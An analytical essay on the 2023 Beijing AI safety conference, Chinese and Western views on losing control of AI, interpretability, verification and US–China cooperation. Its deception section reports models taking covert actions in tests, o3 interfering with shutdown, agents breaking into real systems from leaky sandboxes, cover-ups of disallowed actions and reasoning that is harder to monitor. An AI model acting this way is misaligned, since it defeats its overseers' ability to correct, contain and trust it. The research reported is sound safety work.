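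Russell's most pressing concern was the seemingly unrestrained competition between technology companies. He told Yao that the companies had already said they would keep developing more powerful systems whatever the risks, and that people might lose control of their future as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans. He asked companies to reconsider their strategies and governments to regulate, according to Synced. Altman had told the same forum that GPT-5 was not coming soon, which is some evidence of restraint, though a company can delay one model without promising to stop. Altman and Hassabis both signed the extinction statement and kept building AI, which somewhat supports Russell's view.

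Yao called that moment an important window in which countries urgently needed to reach a consensus and build a structure for governing AI, before anyone created AGI and before an arms race began. It makes sense to agree early because, while nobody knows who will get to AGI first, any country might lose, so every country has something to gain from rules that protect losers. A country that is clearly ahead has much less to gain from such rules.

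Russell's description of the companies suggests that the race had already started, and Washington's chip controls were already eight months old. Yao's window was therefore probably narrower than he implied, and open mainly to governments, which were not yet competing over AGI as openly as the companies were. Yao and Russell continued the conversation that October, when they helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists.

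### Huang Tiejun and the open models

Huang had been writing about machines that surpass people since 2015. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he published an article that year which found no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" and predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them. Hinton and Tegmark gave some of the same reasons in Beijing eight years later: machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. Huang was hopeful because he thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than humanity, but he allowed that people might meet devils instead of angels.

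In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of AGI. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called the uncontrollability of consciousness. Logogram finds much of the paper muddled, and the examples bear this out. In one place "consciousness" seems to mean a humanlike ability to learn, which they want AGI to develop, and in another it is the quality that lets an AGI evade control. They propose instilling human values with evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by varying it and keeping the best versions, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult. The paper shows that Huang took the problem seriously before ChatGPT existed, but he had no solution to it.

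He signed the pause letter in 2023. At the safety forum, he discussed how hard it would be for people to control an entity more intelligent than themselves. According to Concordia AI's summary, he argued that people know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. His view was close to Hinton's and far from that of LeCun, who was "pretty sure" that engineers would manage.

A day earlier Huang had presented WuDao 3.0, which BAAI released for free. Its language models, called Aquila, have 7 billion or 33 billion parameters (weights), with versions for conversation and for writing computer code. The 2021 WuDao had 1.75 trillion, so BAAI was no longer promoting its models on size. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. According to Synced, BAAI claimed Aquila was the first open-source language model to combine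 knowledge of Chinese and English with a licence for commercial use and compliance with China's data requirements.

The last part of that claim is doubtful. BAAI had not published the data it used for the main stage of training, and China Policy could not tell which requirements BAAI meant. The project's page listed ordinary internet sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories, which might not have satisfied the generative AI rules that China was then drafting.

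The release also included image and video models, such as Emu, which generates pictures, and a testing platform called FlagEval. FlagEval launched with 84,433 questions and sorts its tests by more than 30 abilities, 5 tasks and 4 kinds of measurement, which gives over 600 combinations. Synced's description covers accuracy, efficiency and robustness, and mentions research with psychologists and ethicists. It does not mention tests for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people, the one Hinton feared most.

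Huang told the audience that no single institution or company had a monopoly on large models, and that organisations and countries urgently needed to build the basic algorithms of an intelligent society together. He wanted to share the models themselves, while Altman wanted researchers to share safety methods and was vague about sharing models. Aquila was far too weak to pose the danger Huang discussed the next day, so sharing it did not yet conflict with preventing that danger. Sharing would become a problem if BAAI ever had a model that might escape control, because BAAI could not take back the copies.

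Huang kept both positions. In a mid-2025 interview he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. He also claimed that the pause letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet appeared. Logogram rightly calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Elsewhere he called for investing as much in handling the risks as in development, but doubted that this would happen. He has consistently expected AGI around 2045, much later than Altman, which may partly explain why he could see a grave danger and still be in no hurry about it.

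### Others who shared the concern

Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president, hosted a discussion with Tegmark and David Krueger at Tsinghua's Turing Auditorium on 8 June and spoke with Tegmark on stage at the conference the next day. All three had signed the extinction statement. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang runs, reports they agreed that nobody could explain why AI worked as well as it did, so nobody could reliably predict it. This might be tolerable in a chatbot but catastrophic in a system that controlled nuclear weapons. They also agreed that safety research was falling behind, partly because profit-seeking companies controlled development.

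The last point is close to Russell's, and it is more striking from Zhang, who had spent much of his career running companies. Zhang himself proposed the three Rs, "responsive, resilient, responsible", and the rule that ethics and values come before technology. These principles are too general for a developer to use in deciding what not to build. Zhang also did not want to slow development. Less than three weeks later he spoke at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin, and his institute titled its account *AI Era to Instill More Confidence in Entrepreneurs, Researchers, and Enterprises* (2023).

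Tegmark told the conference that China was "uniquely positioned" on AI, as a world leader in science with a growing influence over the rules, according to Global Times. He had some grounds for saying so. Concordia AI observed that summer that China's internet regulator issued new AI rules faster than its American and European counterparts. It had taken nine months over its rules on synthetic media, and would take three over those on generative AI. But neither set of rules covered the danger Tegmark had in mind.

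BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had questioned Altman about open-sourcing. In October, he signed a statement calling for worldwide coordination to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing intolerable risks, according to Tsinghua AIR.

Zeng Yi, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, was probably the most outspoken Chinese scientist that spring. In an interview that Shen (2023) published in a Shanghai newspaper on 12 May, he said that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said companies were rushing into large models and few of them talked about guarding against the risks. He thought six months would not be enough to prepare but would be much better than nothing. He also said the threat was as important as climate change and might be more urgent.

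On 4 June, five days before the conference, the state newspaper Global Times ran an article by Zeng that warned of catastrophic risks and called for global regulation. His institute republished it as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). In July he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them and might need decades to find one. Like Russell, he doubted that generative AI was truly intelligent.

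Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, was on the forum's programme, according to Longport. At a 2022 conference, he said researchers had once expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as intelligent as people, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks fail in ways nobody can predict, and that criminals were using faked videos for fraud. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem. But he has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them, which goes further than his business needs.

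### Growth first

The vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, set a different tone on the morning of 9 June. According to a newspaper report translated by CSIS, he expected the future of AI to lie in links between brains and computers and in people working alongside machines. He said that the world, which used to consist of people and physical things, would now have four elements, with intelligent machines and virtual information as the new ones. (The English version has "four-dimensional", but the Chinese phrase means four parts.) He expected AI to keep producing new forms of intelligence, including "superintelligence", that would be increasingly valuable and disruptive. The next day, Hinton used the word "superintelligence" for what he feared.

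Wu said that ChatGPT had brought the age of general AI closer. He said it was leading a new industrial revolution and changing the social relations of production, a Marxist term for the way a society organises work and ownership. He predicted that it would change who does what in intellectual work such as writing, disrupt the search and advertising businesses, and alter the world economy by making production cheaper. He added that whoever had the advantage in computing power, algorithms and data might command future development. He ended by asking all parties to strengthen international cooperation and open sharing so that AI could develop healthily.

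None of this is a reply to Hinton or Tegmark. The newspaper was a business daily and may have left out whatever Wu said about safety, so the lack of remarks on control in its report is weak evidence of his views. Five months later, he led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI safety summit, where he stressed that AI must remain under human control.

China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had taken that position by July 2023. At the same Security Council meeting as Zeng, he called safety the bottom line and said people had to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Concordia AI took this as a sign that the government knew about extreme risks, but cautioned that nobody could yet say whether it would act on them. A government can also want a stop button for a drone or a power station without believing, as Hinton's followers do, that an AI might talk its operators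 out of pressing it.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, combined the two concerns in a speech at another Beijing forum on 26 May. He talked mostly about the benefits of large models, but also called for people to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI. As far as Concordia AI knew, no head of a major Chinese technology company had done so in public before. Li wanted the leading countries to cooperate on rules, and said a country has to get to the card table first if it wants a say in them. On this view, making AI safe requires building stronger AI, so a company that accepts the argument has no reason to slow down. American laboratories have often made the same argument.

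### Whether rivals could agree on rules

A researcher at the conference told Global Times that it had confirmed his belief in a science without borders. Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, was less sure. He told the newspaper that Chinese experts were fully aware that AI urgently needed regulation, but that geopolitical tensions could make it hard to form an international rule. Some cooperation might be possible in certain areas, he said. He thought the development of large models concerned the "life and death" of human society, and urged some nations to give up their "high walls", a common Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

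Interconnected was more optimistic. Its author, who had worked in the Obama White House, thought the list of speakers showed that China's ability to bring people together was underestimated. LeCun had spoken live from France at four in the morning although BAAI had offered to let him record his talk, and Huang proudly told the audience so. The newsletter argued that no global framework could work without China, and that fear of AI might lead the American and Chinese presidents to meet. But persuading scientists to speak at a conference is far easier than persuading governments to accept inspectors. Wang's forecast has held up better. Official US-China talks on AI stopped after 2024, and Trump and Xi did not agree to restart them until May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

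Some in China regard American talk of AI safety as a cover for holding the country back. At the Security Council, Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing others. ChinaTalk reports that by 2026 an article in the state media was claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The accusation has some basis, since Washington presented its chip controls as a matter of security. But it is an objection to what America does in the name of safety, not to the idea that AI is dangerous. Zhang Jun also called for a stop button in his Security Council speech.

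American sceptics are similarly suspicious of China. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI recalled on Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that influential people in 2023 described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks. Logogram quotes a witness who told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected "there is no parallel conversation going on" in China. The speeches by Yao, Huang and Zeng are enough to refute that, though it is harder to establish how far they spoke for anyone else.

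### How common these views were

Only a few Chinese experts had publicly worried about very advanced AI since 2015 or 2016. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020, but still too few for it to get a dedicated session at either of China's two main AI conferences, BAAI's and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2023 meeting was the first BAAI conference to give a full day to the risks of AGI, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai. The Western speakers therefore arrived as an existing minority interest was becoming respectable.

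Good surveys of Chinese public opinion on AI are scarce. Concordia AI reviewed the available polls in October 2023 and found that they were out of date, had few participants and often asked imprecise questions. They weakly suggested that most people expected more good than harm from AI. In one survey, both members of the public and AI scholars saw an existential risk in AGI but still thought that people should develop it, presumably because they believed the risk could be controlled. Huang held roughly the same position, which suggests that he was less unusual than his signature on the pause letter makes him look.

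Published research is better evidence than survey answers. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted papers on the safety of the most advanced models with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. The number rose from about 6 a month in the seven months from April 2023 to nearly 15 a month in the next six. The count excludes work on smaller models, so it understates the total amount of safety research. The increase had many causes, chiefly ChatGPT, and the Beijing conference's contribution is unknown. Only 11 research groups met the modest standard of having a senior researcher with three such papers in about a year. Alignment was the most popular subject, while research on how the largest models work internally, which Tegmark had urged his audience to take up, was among the least popular.

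Some of this research was under way before Altman asked for it. A group at Peking University had been releasing tools since May 2023 for a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback that it calls safe RLHF. The usual method trains one reward model, so helpfulness and harmlessness get mixed into a single score. The Peking group trains two, one for how helpful an answer is (R) and one for how harmful (C), and sets a limit on average harm. Training then maximises

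R − λC

and raises λ, the price of harm, whenever the average goes over the limit. Suppose one answer scores 8 for help and 5 for harm, and a more careful one scores 6 and 1. With λ at 0.3 the first wins by 6.5 to 5.7. With λ at 1 the careful answer wins by 5 to 3.

This means the developers don't have to guess in advance how heavily to penalize harm, but a limit on average harm still lets some harmful answers through. The group's model, Beaver, did better on safety measures than Alpaca, an American model, but this was not a hard test because Alpaca's makers had done little to make it safe. Concordia AI was unsure how promising the method was.

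Chinese companies did less. By October 2023 several had published safety measures for their chatbots, but the tests they described mostly checked for false or offensive answers and hardly covered the abilities that worried Hinton. The government's content rules gave the companies a strong reason to prevent such answers.

Foreign readers also can't take every public statement at face value. Logogram points out that prominent Chinese scientists avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Some may talk about safety mainly to be seen among the world's far-sighted thinkers. But they were probably not trying to fool foreigners, since most of the remarks Logogram collected come from Chinese-language events not advertised abroad.

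The resources an institution puts into safety help show whether its leaders are sincere about it. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later than Huang and argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. His laboratory has become one of the most active in China on safety and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang's institute, which held the conference, has no comparable record in safety.

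People closer to power have since raised the concern. Zheng Nanning, an engineer from Xi'an who took part in the 2023 conference, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the Shanghai conference reports that in July he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Tegmark had described the same danger in Beijing two years earlier.

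## Can systems smarter than people be kept under control?

None of the Western speakers in Beijing claimed that advanced AI was free of risk or claimed to know that people would lose control of it. During his talk, Tegmark played a clip of an interviewer asking Hinton whether people could control machines that improve themselves. In the captions that PingWest published, Hinton answers, "We don't know. We haven't been there yet. But we can try." LeCun expected careful engineering to succeed. The speakers disagreed on narrower questions.

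| Question | LeCun | Tegmark | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can safety wait until a design exists? | Largely, because nobody can make a machine safe before inventing it | No, people should learn to understand networks now and pause the most powerful ones | No, he asked young researchers to take up the problem |
| Can people correct a first serious mistake? | Yes, getting the costs wrong once would not let AI take over | Not if the mistake is an uncontrollable superintelligence | Doubtful, since the machine could talk its operators round |
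| Do language models lead to AGI? | No, another design will soon replace them | At best as components | His argument covers any digital network |

LeCun and Tegmark were closer on the last question than their joking suggested. Tegmark told Zhang Yaqin after the talk that he was quite confident superintelligence would be "nothing like transformers". This did not reassure him, because he expected the successor to be more powerful and saw no reason people would understand it better unless they worked at it. Hinton's argument does not depend on language models either. The world models LeCun wants to build are also digital networks, so engineers could copy their weights and pool what the copies learn.

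Tegmark rejected the doomer label and called himself the greater optimist about understanding AI. He thought that handing ever more control to machines that people don't understand "will end very badly", and he said nobody had to do it.

### The debate in Toronto

The two men met again on 22 June at a Munk Debate in Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Tegmark and Bengio, of the Montreal institute Mila, for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, against it.

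Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards the opponents, equivalent to about 80 people in a hall of some 2,600 seats. About 64 per cent still agreed with Tegmark and Bengio, but the opponents won because the series' rules reward the side that changes more minds.

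The vote is weak evidence of who was right, and the motion was too loosely worded to distinguish the speakers' positions. A person who thinks the chance of disaster is 1 per cent could reasonably vote either way. LeCun's position in Beijing, that the risks exist but engineers can easily reduce them, is nearly compatible with the motion. Mitchell seems to have taken a different position. A commenter on *did bengio and tegmark lose a debate about ai x risk* recalled her calling such fears ungrounded speculation, partly because people had exaggerated similar dangers before.

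### LeCun's forecast with eighteen months to run

LeCun predicted that by June 2028 nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive language models. The prediction has fared badly so far. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) still called language models the dominant foundation of the AI boom, and the leading systems at the end of the year, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are also language models. A few developers offer diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and then refine it, but these have not displaced autoregressive models, which write one token at a time.

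Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem in writing before answering. The model may try a method, notice that a result is impossible and go back. This violates the independence assumption in LeCun's formula, because what the model writes next depends on whether it has spotted its last mistake. It also violates the more important assumption that an answer stays wrong once it goes wrong.

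A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the reasoning is on the right track, e the chance that a step takes it off track, and r the chance that a step finds and repairs an earlier error. Then

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ)r

If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula, and p shrinks towards zero as the reasoning gets longer. Otherwise, p settles at r/(r + e).

| Chance of repair per step (r), with e at 1% | On track after 100 steps | On track after 10,000 steps |
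|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

So a model doesn't need to be nearly perfect at each step, as long as it is better at finding errors than at making them. The figures are invented, and r is close to zero for a mistake the model can't recognise, such as a false fact it learned in training. But models clearly do produce long chains of correct reasoning. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes Claude writing proofs about software, which a computer then checked. A checker rejects a proof if even one step is invalid. The checker does much of the error-finding in this case, which LeCun might count as a concession to his view that the model alone isn't enough.

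LeCun told the conference that language models have only System 1, quick and automatic thought. Zhang Yaqin, who had spent years on self-driving cars, disagreed on the same stage. He thought machines would manage System 2, deliberate reasoning, in the foreseeable future, and that System 1 was harder because practised drivers act on instincts that nobody knows how to write down. Zhang's prediction was better. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun described fast progress in programming and slow progress in driving, which is roughly the order Zhang expected.

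LeCun has since narrowed his claim. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that today's models are useful and have a market, but answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they would reach human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling them "completely useless, essentially" on signals from video and industrial sensors. Brown University (2026) reports that he complained that hundreds of billions of dollars rest on language models reaching human level, an idea he called "complete BS".

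LeCun also has new evidence for his alternative, world models. On 29 October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), they claim to show that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If the result holds up on other tests, it supports his route to human-level AI, but not his forecast, which was about what people would be using.

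LeCun's forecast will have been wrong if the most popular assistants still generate answers one token at a time on 9 June 2028. His claim about human-level intelligence needs a different test, which can be drawn from the examples he has repeated for three years. The test is whether a system with a language model at its core or a world model will be first to learn to drive in about 20 hours and clear a dinner table it has never seen. His calm about safety depends on the result, because it never extended to superintelligent language models.

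### Deception and the first mistake

Hinton told the Beijing audience that very capable systems would learn to deceive people. There was little to measure then, but researchers have run many tests since.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. They ran OpenAI's models through 26 tests that were not used in training and covered more than 180 simulated settings. The o3 model acted covertly in 13 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained it to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, and the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. The same training lowered the smaller o4-mini's rate from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent.

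A thirtyfold drop supports LeCun's view that engineering works. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests, and nobody knows how much. The tests were also built to tempt the models, so the 13 per cent figure doesn't show how often o3 misled ordinary users.

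Palisade Research, an American group, tested something closer to what Hinton said in Shanghai about agents wanting to survive. It gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. In about four runs out of five, o3 interfered with the shutdown. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 runs out of 100. Two Google DeepMind researchers then changed the instructions to say that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, and the interference stopped.

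Their result suggests that o3 was trying to finish its task and misjudged which instruction mattered more. That is reassuring about its motives, but it does not answer Hinton's argument about agents resisting a shutdown to achieve their goals. The experiment does show that clear instructions worked on a model from early 2025.

In July 2026, outside any simulation, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That summer Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide the break-ins. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey,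 2026) reports that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions in other cases.

LeCun told Forlini he has "zero concerns" about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, blaming sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He has a point about the sandboxes, but Anthropic's own judgement of the models contradicts his. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with what he said in 2023, when he thought people were too sensible to give great power to systems they had not tested in a sandbox. In 2026 the harm occurred during the sandbox tests themselves. Even if it was totally preventable, that doesn't explain why several of the world's best-funded laboratories did not prevent it.

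The record so far favours LeCun on whether people can correct a first mistake. Developers discovered these failures, stopped them and published accounts, and no system stayed out of control. But these are only the failures that people noticed, and the systems mostly weren't hiding them.

Oddly, LeCun was confident in Beijing that engineers could recover from a wrong safety cost, though he gave a language model no chance of recovering from a wrong token. The formula for repair applies to both. Occasional failures of control are bearable as long as people can undo them. If a failure is permanent, r is zero, and even a small risk from each new system adds up. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a permanent failure per system, the chance of getting through 1,000 systems without one is 37 per cent. Hinton and Tegmark believe that r approaches zero for sufficiently capable machines, because a machine that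 can outwit its operators can also outwit the people sent to repair it.

One trend in late 2026 supports their view. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings mean that people see less of how a model reached its decision, though they don't mean that the models are hiding anything.

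Repeating one exercise with each generation of models could come close to settling this. One team gives a copy of a leading model a hidden aim, and another team tries to find it. If the second team keeps succeeding as models improve, that would support LeCun's confidence, but if its success rate falls, that would support Hinton's fear. The exercise can't fully stand in for testing a model that developed its own aim and tried to keep it, which nobody should want to do.

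### How much of a network people can read

Tegmark based his optimism on mechanistic interpretability. He told the Beijing audience that it was much easier than neuroscience, because an AI researcher can measure every neuron and every weight all the time, while a brain researcher can record perhaps a thousand neurons at once, gets noisy data and has to deal with an ethics board.

The main obstacle in 2023 was that individual neurons seemed to make no sense. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. If that is right, reading neurons directly would not work, so researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

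Several groups now think that the field gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's workings as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer had been almost unreadable. Ordinary improvements to its design, with no change in its size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

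*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers the clearest explanation of what went wrong. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic, studied what it contributes when it fires. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the running total that later layers read. An activation of 3 adds 3w and an activation of 1 adds w, so the activation changes how much is added in a fixed direction.

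One neuron in an open model from Meta responds to questions about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which connects inputs that otherwise look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

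They also revisited a kind of result that Tegmark had shown in Beijing. David Bau's group in Boston had located where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited the weights until the model placed the tower in Rome. Facts are more spread out than that example suggests, since making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But most of these neurons represent related concepts, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls the fact.

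Model size remains a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each chosen part of an open Chinese model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They measured sparsity in one model, but inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models in a little-read forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number grew about twentyfold. Someone interpreting a larger model's answer therefore has more neurons to read, even if each one is clear.

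Meanwhile, the largest laboratories have scaled back their goals. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later, from trying to fully explain networks to catching bad behaviour that models don't put into words. Both new goals are closer to Tegmark's modest aims of diagnosing a system and making it more trustworthy than to his real ambition of extracting everything it knows.

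The modest aims are worthwhile. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead, so a developer who checked only the outputs would think it was gone.

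The InceptionV1 result bears on whether safety research can wait for a design. LeCun can point out that much of the improvement came from design changes. Tegmark can reply that people could recognise the improvement only because they had spent years studying neurons in a network nobody uses any more, and that the same methods now work on language models. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, could provide a good test. If the methods researchers use to interpret language models also work on its world models, early research carries over to new designs, and waiting wastes time. The decisive result for interpretability would be researchers examining a leading model's neurons and predicting its behaviour in untested situations more accurately than people who only test its answers.

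### What machine-checked proofs cover

Tegmark also hoped that a superintelligence could write a proof of its own safety and that a short program could check it. AI can already write security proofs for ordinary software, which happened sooner than most people expected. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that people had missed for years. By comparison, experts spent about 20 person-years on the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

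These are proofs about programs that people wrote. One shows, for example, that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not cover how Claude behaves.

Writing a good specification, as Tegmark's plan requires, is difficult even for ordinary programs. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts of this kind, and argues that writing proofs has become easy enough for specification to be the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work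 for a company that sells verification, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, but the sorting example supports their argument.

Proving how a neural network will behave is harder for another reason. Researchers can prove things about small networks by tracking ranges of values. If a unit computes y = 2x₁ − 3x₂, and both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then y must lie between −1.5 and −0.5. This proves that y is negative for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. But the ranges get looser from layer to layer. If the next unit subtracts y from itself, the result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of y gives a range of −1 to 1. After many layers the range may be too wide to prove anything.

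More careful methods keep track of such connections but require much more computing. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used one to prove properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10²³⁴⁹ possible inputs of 500 tokens. Tegmark meant to avoid this difficulty by first replacing the network with readable code. His plan therefore needs complete extraction, which the laboratories no longer treat as a near-term goal.

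Proofs about software could still help with control, and LeCun ought to like this approach. If the sandboxes of 2026 were leaky, a proof that the containing software has no route out would help more than another round of tests. Such a proof would not have caught Anthropic's mistake unless the specification also covered how people set up the network connection. It also would not stop the machine from persuading an operator to let it out, the case Hinton worries about most.

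Tegmark's stronger claim would be settled by a machine-checked proof that a widely used language model, or equally capable code extracted from one, never does a specific harmful thing on any input of realistic length. A sensible first target is a narrow property that people can state exactly, such as never sending a stored password to an outside address.

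## Should Western AI leaders work with Chinese researchers on safety?

Altman, Hinton and Tegmark all wanted Chinese and Western researchers to work together on controlling machines much smarter than people, which nobody has yet shown how to do. Critics in the United States thought this would help a rival. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "work together". A public lecture contains only information that anyone can get, but two laboratories that jointly test an unreleased model have to show each other things they normally keep secret.

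### The case for working together

Altman's main reason was talent, and he had better evidence for it than he used. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates had set up in Beijing, introduced deep residual networks. Each layer of such a network adds something to its input instead of replacing it, so that an input x becomes

x + F(x)

A layer with nothing useful to add can set F(x) to zero and pass its input on unchanged. This let engineers train networks with over a hundred layers, and transformers use the same technique. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the laboratory as an example of American investment in China that advanced AI everywhere. It also reports that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries,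 and that in 2017 China passed Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, though, so the field could probably progress without Chinese co-authors, but more slowly.

Critics of such cooperation can cite the same laboratory as a warning. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that builds open models. Bucknall and colleagues also accept that American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost.

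The second argument is that an uncontrolled system harms everyone, which Tegmark expressed as a "suicide race". Christina Knight and Scott Singer make a similar argument about misuse in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article. Someone who wants to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid can use a Chinese model as easily from the United States as from China. They cite US government research on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, which accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting round a model's safeguards worked on DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones.

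On those figures, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers built better safeguards. But DeepSeek publishes its models, so users can remove the safeguards. Sharing knowledge would help more if it changed what developers do before they publish, for example by giving them a test for whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The third argument is that scientists can talk when governments cannot. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that Chinese and American experts quietly kept meeting unofficially while official trust weakened. They discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and the definitions of terms. Xiao's best point is that governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim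 was another AI company. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether anyone in Washington had ordered it. An American contact who could explain how such agents go wrong would have helped them.

It is hard to tell how much the unofficial meetings achieve because attendees rarely say much in public. In the article, Xiao also asks Washington for a "shift in mindset" and makes no comparable request of Beijing.

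### What the critics objected to

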